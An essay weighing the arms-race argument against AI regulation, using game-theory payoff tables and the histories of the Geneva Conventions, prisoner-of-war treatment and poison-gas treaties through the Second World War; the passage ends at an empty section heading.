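# Can AI regulation survive an arms race? Lessons from the Geneva Conventions, the chemical weapons ban and other agreements between rivals

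## The arms-race argument and the appeal to history

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means binding rules on how people build, sell and use AI systems. The debate now mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most companies that build these models are American or Chinese. Opponents of regulation often point out that the two countries are in an arms race, a competition in which each state builds up its weapons or military technology because its rival does. The standard case is the Cold War. At its peak, the United States and the Soviet Union held over 70,000 nuclear weapons, as Conn recalled in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (2017).

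According to the race argument, a country should regulate AI little or not at all, because regulation would let a rival overtake it. The usual answer is that bitter rivals have agreed to limits before, on poison gas, germ weapons, battleships and missiles. How good that answer is depends on the kind of race and the kind of limit being considered.

### The race argument at full strength

The serious version of the arms-race argument rests on a decisive advantage, a lead so large that a rival could no longer resist or punish the state holding it. Some people expect such a lead to come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most cognitive tasks, or from the next step, superintelligence, which would far exceed them at nearly all cognitive tasks. A lazier version objects that every rule is a burden and therefore helps China, but that objection would count against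 regulating almost any industry.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, made the arms-race argument in 2024. He reasoned that governments alert enough to take the dangers of AI seriously would also see the military stakes, and that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". He argued that any treaty would be unstable because "breakout", a sudden dash by one party, would be too easy. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post by a philosophy teacher who rejects the argument, quotes him at length, along with a newer point from the commentator Hunter Ash. Ash argues that nuclear deterrence works because a state can build bombs without firing them, whereas building AGI is the same act as "firing" it. In his view, a country that held back while its rival built AGI in secret would have nothing to retaliate with.

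A government can accept the arms-race argument even if it thinks AI is dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese domination at least as bad as losing control, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%. The comparison is correct, but it treats the 20% as fixed. An agreement that brought that figure below 10% would reverse the decision, so the example supports seeking an agreement as much as it supports racing.

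Katzke and Futerman also say the argument works only if the gain in military power comes as a jump, the gain undoes the other side's nuclear deterrent, and governments understand all this in advance. If the gains came gradually, a rival could keep rough parity, and a state could make up a few months lost to safety testing. So the argument is much stronger against a halt to superintelligence than against, say, a duty to report accidents, though politicians use it against both.

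It is disputed whether China is racing at all. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which pointed to a superintelligence roadmap from the Chinese company Alibaba, backed by over $53 billion of investment. The institute warned that a unilateral halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". By contrast, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public conduct to suggest that it is rushing to build superintelligence. A company's investment plan is weak evidence of a state programme. But fear alone can sustain the race argument, and Rendall and his co-authors accept that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that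 it already does.

### Hinton's reply

The best-known source of the historical reply is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He left Google in May 2023 to warn about the technology. That month, *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) reported his suggestion that a global agreement like the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) might be a good first step towards rules against weaponised AI. The 1993 treaty, in force since 1997, bans making, holding and using chemical weapons and provides for inspections. Hamilton cautioned that it did not prevent what investigators found were likely Syrian attacks with chlorine and sarin in 2017 and 2018.

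Hinton returned to the comparison in an April 2024 interview with the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, reported in *Godfather of AI warns of 'battle robots' of the future*. He thought "battle robots" were inevitable and would make it easier for rich countries to wage war on poor ones. "We may get things like the Geneva Convention eventually", he said, but only after "very nasty things happen first, just like with chemical weapons". This offers little reassurance, because he expected limits to come late, if they come at all. The year before, MIT Sloan had reported his worry that it would probably be impossible to limit AI development at all.

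Both remarks are about weapons. When Hinton discusses the danger that AI might escape human control, he appeals to shared interest instead. "We're all in the same boat," he says in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, and he compares the situation to nuclear war, which everyone loses. In Shanghai in July 2025, he again named preventing AI from replacing humans as the one aim that could unite all nations, as Pandaily reported in *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025*.

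Others have since extended the analogy from weapons to the development of a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military uses. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) would limit compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models. It borrows principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) complained that the nuclear parallel was distorting the debate on regulation. Some advocates are cautious about the comparison themselves. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, who wants a treaty, says the weapons bans show only that people have done such things before "to some extent", not that a ban on superintelligence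 would be normal.

### The same race as two different games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show where the two sides disagree. Its most famous example is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the research organisation RAND in 1950. In the version used here, the United States and China each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to restrain themselves or to race. The first number in the table is the value of the result to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

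| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Take the American side. If China restrains itself, racing brings 5 and restraint 3. If China races, racing brings 1 and restraint 0. Racing is better either way, and since China faces the same numbers, both race and end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Promises are no help, because each side gains by breaking a promise that the other keeps. (Rivals who meet the same choice year after year have further reasons to hold back.)

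The argument depends on racing alone being worth 5. If the winner could lose control of what it has built and suffer the disaster too, racing alone might be worth only 2.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now, if China restrains itself, the United States does better to do the same, 3 against 2. If China races, the United States still prefers to race, 1 against 0. Both mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore stable, in the sense that neither side gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma. (In reality the danger would lower the other results of racing as well. If it pulled mutual racing below what a state gets by restraining itself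 alone, restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did.)

If AI is dangerous enough, racing is worse than nobody building it, even for a side that races alone. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the size of the disaster and *q* the chance that the winner loses control, and count a world where nobody builds as zero. Racing alone is then worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that if the disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, any risk above 10% makes racing a losing choice. Ash had written that the risk would need to be "well north of 50%", but the threshold is that high only for someone who thinks human extinction is no worse than victory is good.

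*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), includes the size of the prize in its model. The first country to reach AGI receives *A*, the second receives *B*, and both lose *c* if either has cut safety to go faster. A country that keeps to the slower pace while its rival accelerates has a probability *x*, below one half, of getting there first. Accelerating against a slower rival therefore gains a country an extra (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds *c*, and mutual restraint is stable if it is less than *c*. Restraint can therefore come from fear of disaster, but also from anything that narrows the gap between first and second place, such as sharing the benefits.

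Roussel and his co-authors go further and let the rivals differ in strength. They assume that a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. For two evenly matched states, with a winner-takes-all prize and little doubt about the technology, their formulas give two thresholds. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each holds back whatever the other does. The stag hunt lies between these thresholds. They concede that the room for a halt currently seems limited, but think it is growing as the perceived danger rises.

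These models are not independent confirmations, because each assumes a cost that falls on both sides, and restraint follows mathematically once that cost is large enough. Without it, the dilemma returns. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), for instance, measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. It leaves out loss of control on the ground that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and misaligned AI a prospective one, so under its formula any country that pauses alone must lose. Officials may well think this way. The models refute the claim that rivals must race whatever the danger, but they don't measure how much danger Washington or Beijing perceives.

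Even in a stag hunt with the payoffs in the second table, a state does better by holding back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one half. If the payoff for holding back alone is −10 instead of 0, that chance must be above eleven in twelve, about 92%. This is another form of Ash's worry, because a decisive advantage does not turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it makes it far more harmful to trust a rival wrongly. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification, or checking that the other party is keeping an agreement, need not be perfect because mutual restraint is so much better than mutual racing. Mutual restraint is much better, but the harm of being the only one to hold back raises the confidence a state needs, so they are probably too relaxed on this point. In Conn's article, the computer scientist Dan Weld foresaw an everyday version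 of the problem, in which each side says that it is not racing, only making its own weapons more accurate.

The two games may also fit different kinds of AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats a contest over autonomous strike drones as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. That seems about right, because a drone that works as intended harms mainly the enemy, while a superintelligence out of control would harm its builder too. Hinton's weapons treaties therefore fit the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation is harder. That makes them encouraging, but the countries that signed them were not giving up a technology expected to cure diseases and run offices.

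### The Geneva Conventions and the Geneva Protocol

Hinton's remark to RTÉ also contains a common confusion, since he mentions "the Geneva Convention" together with chemical weapons. The Geneva Conventions are four treaties that states adopted on 12 August 1949. They protect wounded soldiers, shipwrecked sailors, prisoners of war and civilians, but do not ban any weapon. A separate treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but lets states continue to make and store them.

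People confuse the Geneva Protocol with the Geneva Conventions partly because both are named after the same city and the Conventions later acquired protocols of their own. An opinion article in the Kyiv Post names both treaties correctly in its first sentence but ends by asking for AI weapons rules in a new protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under a different treaty, the 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons, as Ulgen notes in *Technological Innovations and the Changing Character of Warfare*. The confusion matters because the 1949 Conventions are a precedent for treating people in enemy hands decently, which is very different from giving up a weapon.

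### Four things "regulation" can mean

"Rivals have regulated dangerous technology before" can refer to four different kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | What it limits | Example | Must the rival agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic law | What people and companies do within one jurisdiction | The European Union's AI Act of 2024 | No |
| Rule on use in war | What armed forces do with weapons, or to people | The Geneva Protocol of 1925 | Normally, though each side may keep its weapons |
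| Cap on quantity | How much of something a state may have | Treaty limits on battleships and nuclear missiles | Yes |
| Ban on possession | Making or holding a thing at all | The CWC of 1993 | Yes |

A precedent for one kind of rule is not automatically a precedent for another. Under a rule on use, each side can keep the weapon and threaten to answer in kind, so each can have reason to obey the rule for as long as the other does. A ban on possession removes that threat, so a state will want some other assurance, such as inspections. Caps depend on counting, and Rendall and his co-authors remark that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. A domestic law needs no foreign signature, so the question is how much it slows AI development, and the history of poison gas provides no evidence about that.

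The AI proposals are just as varied. A treaty on Hinton's battle robots could restrict their use or ban them outright. A compute cap limits a quantity. The statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which Hinton signed in October 2025, is closest to a ban on possession. If Ash is right that building a superintelligence and firing it are one act, a rule on its use would come too late. Katzke and Futerman think a general AI treaty is unlikely to succeed because military and civilian systems are nearly indistinguishable. They would cover military drones and superintelligence in separate agreements.

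## The Geneva Conventions: rules that enemies accepted for people, not weapons

The first Geneva Convention, of August 1864, dealt only with wounded and sick soldiers. Henri Dunant, a Swiss businessman, had campaigned for it after seeing the untended wounded at the Battle of Solferino in 1859, and he helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). States revised the treaty in 1906. Prisoners of war came under separate rules, the Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907, which proved too vague in the First World War. The warring states filled some of the gaps through agreements at Berne in 1917 and 1918, while still fighting each other. In 1929 states updated the convention on the wounded and added a full convention on prisoners, which forbade reprisals against them.

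Civilians had no effective treaty protection before the Second World War, as the U.S. Army Judge Advocate General's Legal Center and School notes in its edition of the *Final Record* of the 1949 conference. Delegates met in Geneva from 21 April to 12 August 1949, revised three older treaties and wrote a new one for civilians.

| 1949 Convention | Whom it protects | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| First | Wounded and sick soldiers on land | Collect and treat them whichever side they fought on; spare medical staff and hospitals |
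| Second | Wounded, sick and shipwrecked forces at sea | Rescue and treat them; spare hospital ships |
| Third | Prisoners of war | House, feed and treat them humanely; admit outside visitors; send them home when the fighting ends |
| Fourth | Civilians in enemy hands, above all under occupation | Take no hostages; impose no collective punishments; deport nobody from occupied territory |

The four conventions also share an article that sets a minimum standard for civil wars. On paper, the duties do not depend on the enemy's behaviour, since each convention forbids reprisals against the people it protects. All 196 states that could be expected to join have done so, including the United States, China and Russia.

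### A humanitarian conference in the Cold War

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, seventeen days after the conference closed. The Cold War was already well under way. Moscow decided to attend only on 15 April, less than a week before the opening, according to *The Great Humanitarian* (2019), a history of the Soviet role.

Rules on weapons were proposed early, but the great powers kept them out. Van Dijk (2022), a historian writing on the ICRC's blog, describes how Jean Pictet, the organisation's leading drafter, wanted rules against indiscriminate bombing, while Max Huber, its former president, expected fierce resistance from the Americans and the British. Under heavy pressure from both, the ICRC put the subject off until after 1949. The Swiss government also promised the two powers that it would not raise legal questions they considered "political", so that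 they would not walk out.

The Soviet delegation had less to lose from such questions. Van Dijk (2022) writes in *Preparing for War* that the Soviets tried to extend the treaties to whole civilian populations, hoping to curb American air power and score propaganda points. A review of the book on the legal website Just Security recounts that the conference deflected attempts to outlaw nuclear weapons and indiscriminate bombing on the grounds that these subjects belonged to the Hague rules on warfare and the new United Nations, not to the Red Cross. The review also quotes a franker British Foreign Office memo, according to which every great power meant to bomb the other side's cities whenever that was useful.

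The procedural argument was not entirely a pretext. According to a committee report in the official record of the Diplomatic Conference of Geneva, delegates pointed out that states would have sent different specialists if the task had been to revise the laws of war as a whole. But the United Nations, to which the delegates had referred the bomb, could not agree on it either. A resolution published by the United Nations (1949) shows that its Atomic Energy Commission considered a Soviet proposal to start drafting a ban on atomic weapons at once on 29 July 1949, while the Geneva conference was still sitting. The commission suspended its work the same day. A working committee had earlier voted 7 to 2 to end its own discussion of atomic proposals, with only the Soviet Union and Ukraine against, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

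### What the Soviet bloc held back

Some delegations signed on 12 August 1949. Others wanted their governments to study the texts first, and a second ceremony followed on 8 December, according to the Diplomatic Conference of Geneva's *Official Ceremony for the Signature of the Geneva Conventions* (1949). The Soviet Union, which by then had the atomic bomb, signed on 12 December and ratified in 1954. In its declaration, reproduced in WIPO's *Contracting Parties/Signatories Fourth 1949 Geneva Convention Russian Federation*, it complained that the Fourth Convention did not cover civilians in territory the enemy had not occupied, who were the people exposed to bombing from the air.

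The Soviets also attached reservations, which are statements by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty. The most consequential concerned Article 85 of the Third Convention, under which prisoners keep its protection even after a conviction for crimes they committed before capture. The text published by the ICRC shows the Soviet Union refusing to extend that protection to anyone its courts convicted of war crimes or crimes against humanity. Poland and other allies followed, and China made a similar reservation in 1956. North Vietnam, which had made one too, later called captured American pilots war criminals and denied them prisoner-of-war status. (The United States and Britain made a reservation of their own, to keep wider powers to execute people in occupied territory.)

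Another Soviet reservation dealt with oversight. Under the Conventions, a neutral state called a "protecting power" looks after one side's people when they are under the other side's control. If there is no protecting power, the captor can ask a substitute to take on the role. The Soviet Union would not accept a substitute without the consent of the captives' own government. In Geneva, its delegation had also tried to bar protecting powers from infringing a state's sovereignty or acting against its security or military needs. The conference rejected that proposal, which would have let a captor shut them out almost at will. *The Great Humanitarian* credits the Soviets with backing several of the boldest humanitarian proposals, but concludes that their resistance to outside visits, including to the Gulag camps, left some of the protections vulnerable.

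### Why the rivals agreed

Shock at the Second World War only partly explains the civilian treaty. The conference's committee report states that the war's savagery had appalled every delegation, and that all of them wanted to prohibit what certain governments had done to civilians in their power. There is no reason to doubt this. But British delegates opposed restrictions on bombing a few years after the Blitz, and the ICRC dropped a proposal to protect people persecuted by their own state, as German Jews had been, even though the Holocaust was the obvious case for it.

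Huber explained that last omission by arguing that the ICRC could act successfully only where there was reciprocity, meaning that each side keeps a rule because the other does, and a government that persecutes its own citizens faces no other side holding hostages in return. With enemy prisoners, by contrast, both armies expect to lose men to capture and want them back alive, and each holds people the other cares about. The treaties were strongest where this reciprocity existed.

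The rules also did little to weaken a country's military. A prisoner is already out of the fight, and feeding him weakens a country far less than giving up a bomber fleet would. Proposals that would have required greater military sacrifices were dropped before the signing or never negotiated.

Van Dijk adds that fear of the next war helped the negotiations. Delegates from countries that Germany had occupied wanted protection against the next occupier, and officials everywhere were thinking about their own soldiers. The Americans and Soviets sometimes voted for each other's proposals, which is useful evidence against the idea that rivalry rules out agreement. The talks still came close to failing. The British delegation seriously considered walking out over partisans, bombing and the death penalty, and both Britain and the United States considered not signing the civilian treaty.

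### Morrow's study of compliance

The political scientist James Morrow has studied more systematically than most whether states then obey such treaties. Chilton's *Gaming the Laws of War* reports that Morrow's data cover wars between states from 1899 to 1991. Each entry records how one state treated one enemy on one of nine issues, including prisoners, civilians, bombing and chemical weapons. Germany's treatment of Soviet prisoners and the Soviet Union's treatment of German prisoners are therefore separate entries. Morrow and Jo, who built the dataset, scored five aspects of each case, including the quality of the evidence, and combined them into a single measure of compliance.

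Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, called the overall record mixed and drew several findings from the data:

- Reciprocity is stronger when both enemies have ratified the relevant treaty.
- Democracies that ratify are more likely to comply than those that do not.
- Ratification makes no difference to the behaviour of non-democracies.
- Compliance is worse on issues where individual soldiers have more scope to break the rules.

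The last finding explains much of the variation between issues. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, judged that states had mostly kept the chemical weapons treaties, that limits on attacking civilians had mostly failed, and that the record on prisoners was in between. A gas attack requires stockpiles, training and orders from above, whereas a single soldier can shoot a surrendering enemy without his government knowing.

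In Morrow's account, the enemy enforces the rules. The law professor Posner writes in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy* that a state keeps a rule if the enemy's retaliation would hurt it more than cheating would temporarily help it. Retaliation requires someone to tell whether a violation was policy or an accident. Morrow (2014) therefore expects some violations in some wars, partly because states hope for an advantage and partly because individual crimes produce "noise". He also expects the victim to respond in kind.

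These statistics don't establish causation. Two enemies may both behave badly because each is responding to the other, or because the war is especially hateful. States that ratify may also have meant to behave well anyway. Still, the result for non-democracies is a reason to worry about any AI agreement that relies on China's signature alone. Morrow's evidence suggests that the signature would be a poor guide to China's conduct and that America's ability to respond would matter much more.

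The treaties themselves reject this logic, since they forbid reprisals against prisoners. The Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* argues that direct reciprocity still persists as a habit that helps establish compliance, alongside a looser form of reciprocity in which states protect their reputation and soldiers protect their self-image.

### Prisoners of war, 1939–1945

The Second World War is the hardest test of the reciprocity explanation. Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States had ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners. The Soviet Union had not joined it, and Japan had signed but never ratified it. The figures below are approximate. Those for Germans in Soviet hands are particularly disputed, and Soviet records give lower numbers than a West German commission did.

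| Prisoners | Captor | Captured | Died | Death rate | Both sides had ratified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American and British | Germany and Italy | 235,000 | 9,300 | 4% | Yes |
| American and British | Japan | 132,000 | 36,000 | 27% | No |
| German | Soviet Union | 2.4–3.1 million | 0.36–1.1 million | 15–36% | No |
| Soviet | Germany | 5.7 million | 3.3 million | 58% | No |

Soviet prisoners held by Germany were thus more than fourteen times as likely to die as American or British ones. This difference fits Morrow's finding about joint ratification, and there is direct evidence of reciprocity in the west. After the Dieppe raid of August 1942, Germany accused Allied troops of tying up captives and began shackling prisoners in return. Britain and Canada then shackled German prisoners. Both sides held large numbers of men, and the retaliation went no further than shackling.

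The explanation works less well in the east. About two million Soviet prisoners had died by early 1942, mostly of hunger, cold, disease and shooting. The Soviet Union held few Germans at the time, so these deaths cannot have been retaliation for its treatment of German prisoners. Before the invasion, the German high command had ordered its troops to shoot captured political commissars. In July 1941 the Soviet Union offered, through Sweden, to observe the older Hague rules if Germany did the same, but Germany did not accept. When the head of German military intelligence protested about the treatment of Soviet prisoners that September, Field Marshal Keitel dismissed his objections as a chivalrous idea of warfare that had no place in the destruction of an ideology.

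Germany and the Soviet Union never established reciprocity because Germany did not want it. German leaders expected to win within months and then rule the territory, so they gave little thought to what a surviving Soviet state might do to captured Germans. They also regarded Soviet soldiers as racially and politically unworthy of protection. The Soviet Union had not ratified the prisoner-of-war convention, which gave them a legal excuse, but it is hard to believe that ratification would have saved most of the Soviet prisoners who died.

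The great majority of French prisoners survived German captivity, even though France had no captives left to retaliate against. Under the armistice of June 1940, it had to hand back its German prisoners, while Germany kept well over a million French ones. Germany had other reasons to spare them, including their labour and the cooperation of the Vichy government. The threat of retaliation probably helped to protect British and American prisoners, but German policy towards each nation mattered at least as much.

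The German expectation of quick victory is the most troubling part of this history in light of the race argument. A government that believes it is about to gain a decisive advantage has little reason to fear retaliation in kind, and supporters of the argument expect the winner of an AI race to think the same way.

### Present compliance and the 1977 Protocols

Prisoners still give enemies something to trade. UN monitors have documented widespread Russian torture of Ukrainian prisoners of war, but in May 2025 Russia and Ukraine each released 1,000 captives within three days. Each government could count the people coming home but could not check in the same way what happened in the other side's camps. The ICRC was worried enough about compliance that in September 2024 it launched a campaign with six states, including China and France, to renew political commitment to the laws of war.

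States adopted the bombing rules that Pictet had wanted 28 years late, in the two Additional Protocols of 1977. Protocol I covers international wars. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from military targets and bans indiscriminate attacks. Protocol II extends the protections in civil wars. China joined both in 1983 and the Soviet Union in 1989, and Russia remains a party. The United States signed both but has ratified neither. President Reagan rejected Protocol I in 1987, chiefly because he thought it gave legal standing to guerrillas and terrorists, and the Senate has never approved Protocol II. China and Russia have therefore formally accepted more than the United States has, but Russia has still struck Ukrainian cities and power stations, which seems to fit Morrow's result for non-democracies.

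Even Protocol I did not restrict the nuclear arms race. When the United States signed, it declared its understanding that the new rules did not regulate or prohibit the use of nuclear weapons, and Britain and France later took the same position. The superpowers built most of their nuclear weapons after signing the 1949 Conventions, which did not prohibit them from doing so. An AI agreement on the same model could require armed forces to protect prisoners and civilians whatever software they used, while still allowing every laboratory in both countries to build more powerful systems as fast as it could.

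## Poison gas from 1899 to 1945: a failed ban, a weak treaty and a war without gas in Europe

The rules on poison gas, unlike the 1949 Conventions, were meant to keep a weapon out of war. Morrow judged that states had mostly obeyed them, so gas is a more promising precedent for AI than the treatment of prisoners. But the first ban collapsed within sixteen years, and its replacement put no limit on how much gas a state could make.

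### The 1899 declaration and the cylinders at Ypres

At a peace conference in The Hague in July 1899, states agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases", in the words of the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*. No army had such a shell yet. The political scientists Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter. The American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, opposed it because he saw no sense in being squeamish about gas when a torpedo could drown a whole crew. The United States never joined the declaration.

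The 1899 declaration had several loopholes. It covered only projectiles, so it did not ban gas released by other means. The projectile's "sole object" also had to be spreading gas, which excluded a shell that also scattered shrapnel. The declaration applied only between its parties, and it stopped binding all of them if a non-party joined the war on either side.

France fired tear-gas grenades in August 1914, to little effect. Germany tried irritant shells against the British that October and against the Russians in January 1915, and these failed too, according to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*. *Germany's Use of Chemical Warfare in World War I* recounts that Germany did not want to break the Hague rules first, so it looked for signs that the Allies had already broken them. The signs it found were the French grenades and newspaper stories about a French explosive that supposedly gave off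 deadly fumes.

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops under the direction of the chemist Fritz Haber opened 5,730 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine into the Allied trenches. The legal historian Miloš Vec, in Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues' *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (2017), describes how people involved in the gas war later justified it by arguing that a cylinder is not a projectile. This argument is weak because separate Hague rules, which all the major powers had ratified (NDU Press, 2020), forbade poison and poisoned weapons outright.

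The loophole soon stopped mattering. In 1916 both France and Germany were firing lethal gas shells, the French ones with only enough explosive to break the case open, and these violated the declaration under any reading of "sole object". The declaration lapsed under its own terms when the United States entered the war in April 1917.

### Escalation, 1915–1918

Before the gas attack at Ypres, Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, a German army commander, worried that the Allies would retaliate with gas and that the prevailing wind would favour them. The German chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, went ahead anyway. He regarded the attack mainly as a diversion to hide troop movements to the east, and he had no reserves ready to exploit the gap it opened. Germany therefore used up the surprise of a new weapon and gained some prisoners, guns and a strip of ground.

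The British cabinet met several times before it approved retaliation. At Loos, on 25 September 1915, British troops released chlorine in nearly still air, and some of it hung around their own trenches. In three days, British gas injured more than 2,600 British soldiers and killed seven.

After that, each side looked for gases that would defeat the other's masks. Germany introduced phosgene against the British in December 1915 and mustard gas, which burns the skin as well as the lungs, in July 1917. In its first three weeks of use, mustard gas caused 14,276 British casualties, more than all earlier gas attacks on the British combined. The Allies had their own mustard gas by the last months of the war, when gas shells made up about half of German artillery ammunition, 35% of French and 25% of British.

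The casualty figures are rough. According to 1914-1918-online, the data are dependable for only four countries, with 186,000 British, 130,000 French, 107,000 German and 73,000 American soldiers killed or injured. Spartacus Educational's *Poison Gases in the First World War* gives a total of 91,198 deaths. This total is far less exact than it looks, because 56,000 of the deaths are Russian and historians dispute the Russian numbers. The same source cites the commander of Britain's gas troops, who counted 181,053 British casualties, of whom 6,109 died, or about one in thirty. Gas caused less than 1% of all deaths in the war, according to the University of Kansas Medical Center's *Gas in the Great War*. It mainly wore soldiers out, because men who had to fight for hours in masks could barely see or think.

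### What the Geneva Protocol bans and what it leaves legal

After the war, the chemical industry and the armies' gas departments exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and protect their budgets. Price and Tannenwald argue that this backfired, because frightened people wanted a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts advised that states could at most forbid gas attacks on cities. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use instead. Delegates agreed partly because they thought they were only repeating older promises. The treaty never took effect, because France disliked its submarine clauses and refused to ratify it.

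The next attempt at a ban came at a 1925 conference in Geneva on the arms trade. The United States proposed to ban exports of poison gas, France suggested a protocol on its use, and Poland asked to add bacteriological weapons. The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) counts 44 delegations at the six-week talks. The resulting protocol, signed on 17 June, is barely a page long.

The Geneva Protocol does not cover the manufacture of gas. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2026) recounts that military officers advising the League of Nations had concluded in 1920 that limits on peacetime production would not stop anyone using gas in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. The French delegate René Viviani argued that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be harder than for guns because of what gas is made from. AI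 negotiators now face this dual-use problem, which the Protocol avoided by regulating only use.

A party to the Geneva Protocol could research, produce and store gas without limit or inspection. It could also use gas against a state that had not joined, or against rebels and colonial subjects. The parties agreed to be bound only "as between themselves", which Zanders reads as a contract that no longer applies once one side breaks it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union made this explicit in reservations, each declaring that the Protocol would cease to bind it towards an enemy if that enemy or one of its allies used gas. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* describes the treaty as a no-first-use agreement.

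The United States had proposed the talks on gas but took fifty years to ratify the resulting Protocol. The Senate's foreign relations committee approved it in 1926. General Amos Fries, who headed the army's Chemical Warfare Service, then led a campaign against it, with support from the chemical industry, the American Chemical Society and veterans' groups, according to *U.S. Ratification Failure*. Senator David Reed argued that gas was kinder than shrapnel and that the treaty would stop America "from using gas against the next savage race" it fought. The Senate did not vote, and President Truman later withdrew the treaty.

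The Vietnam War delayed ratification again, because American forces were using tear gas and herbicides there and most other governments thought the Protocol covered both. President Nixon resubmitted it in 1970 with an interpretation that exempted them, which the committee would not accept. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous*, the deadlock ended in December 1974, when President Ford kept the interpretation but gave up most first uses of tear gas and herbicides as a matter of policy. The Senate approved the Protocol unanimously, and the United States ratified it in 1975.

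### Ethiopia and China

Italy ratified the Protocol in 1928. It invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935, and Ethiopia joined the Protocol four days later, so the treaty covered both countries when Italian aircraft began dropping and spraying mustard gas that December. Ethiopia had no gas and hardly any aircraft. Italy's excuse, which Price and Tannenwald quote, was that Ethiopia was not worthy of "the rank of a civilized nation". The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions over the invasion, but they excluded oil, and the League lifted them in July 1936 after Italy had won.

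Japan had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970, so it was not legally bound by that treaty when it used gas in China. Its army had secretly made gas since 1929, according to *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*, and used it extensively against Chinese forces, who could not retaliate with gas. No court held anyone responsible after the war.

Japan was more careful outside China. In July 1940 Emperor Hirohito approved the use of gas in southern China, but when the army moved into southern French Indochina a year later, the army's chief of staff explicitly prohibited it. Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), a blog post, attributes the difference to fear of Western retaliation. That is an inference, but it is hard to think of a better explanation.

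Threats on behalf of a third country were less effective. In June 1942 President Roosevelt warned that the United States would retaliate if Japan kept using gas against China. Japan kept using it, and the United States did not retaliate.

### Large stocks and no gas war in Europe

Britain and Germany pledged to each other at the start of the war not to use gas first, but both still expected it to be used. Britain had already given civilians tens of millions of gas masks, and the main powers built up stocks of tens of thousands of tonnes of gas. No gas war followed, though there were isolated incidents. In 1942 German troops forced toxic smoke or gas into quarries near Kerch, in Crimea, where Soviet soldiers and civilians were hiding.

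Nazi Germany did, however, use gas to murder more than two million people, the great majority of them Jews, in death camps in occupied Poland. It used Zyklon B, a cyanide pesticide, at Auschwitz and Majdanek, and engine exhaust at Treblinka, Belzec, Sobibor and Chelmno. Any explanation of German restraint on the battlefield has to be compatible with these murders.

### Fear of retaliation

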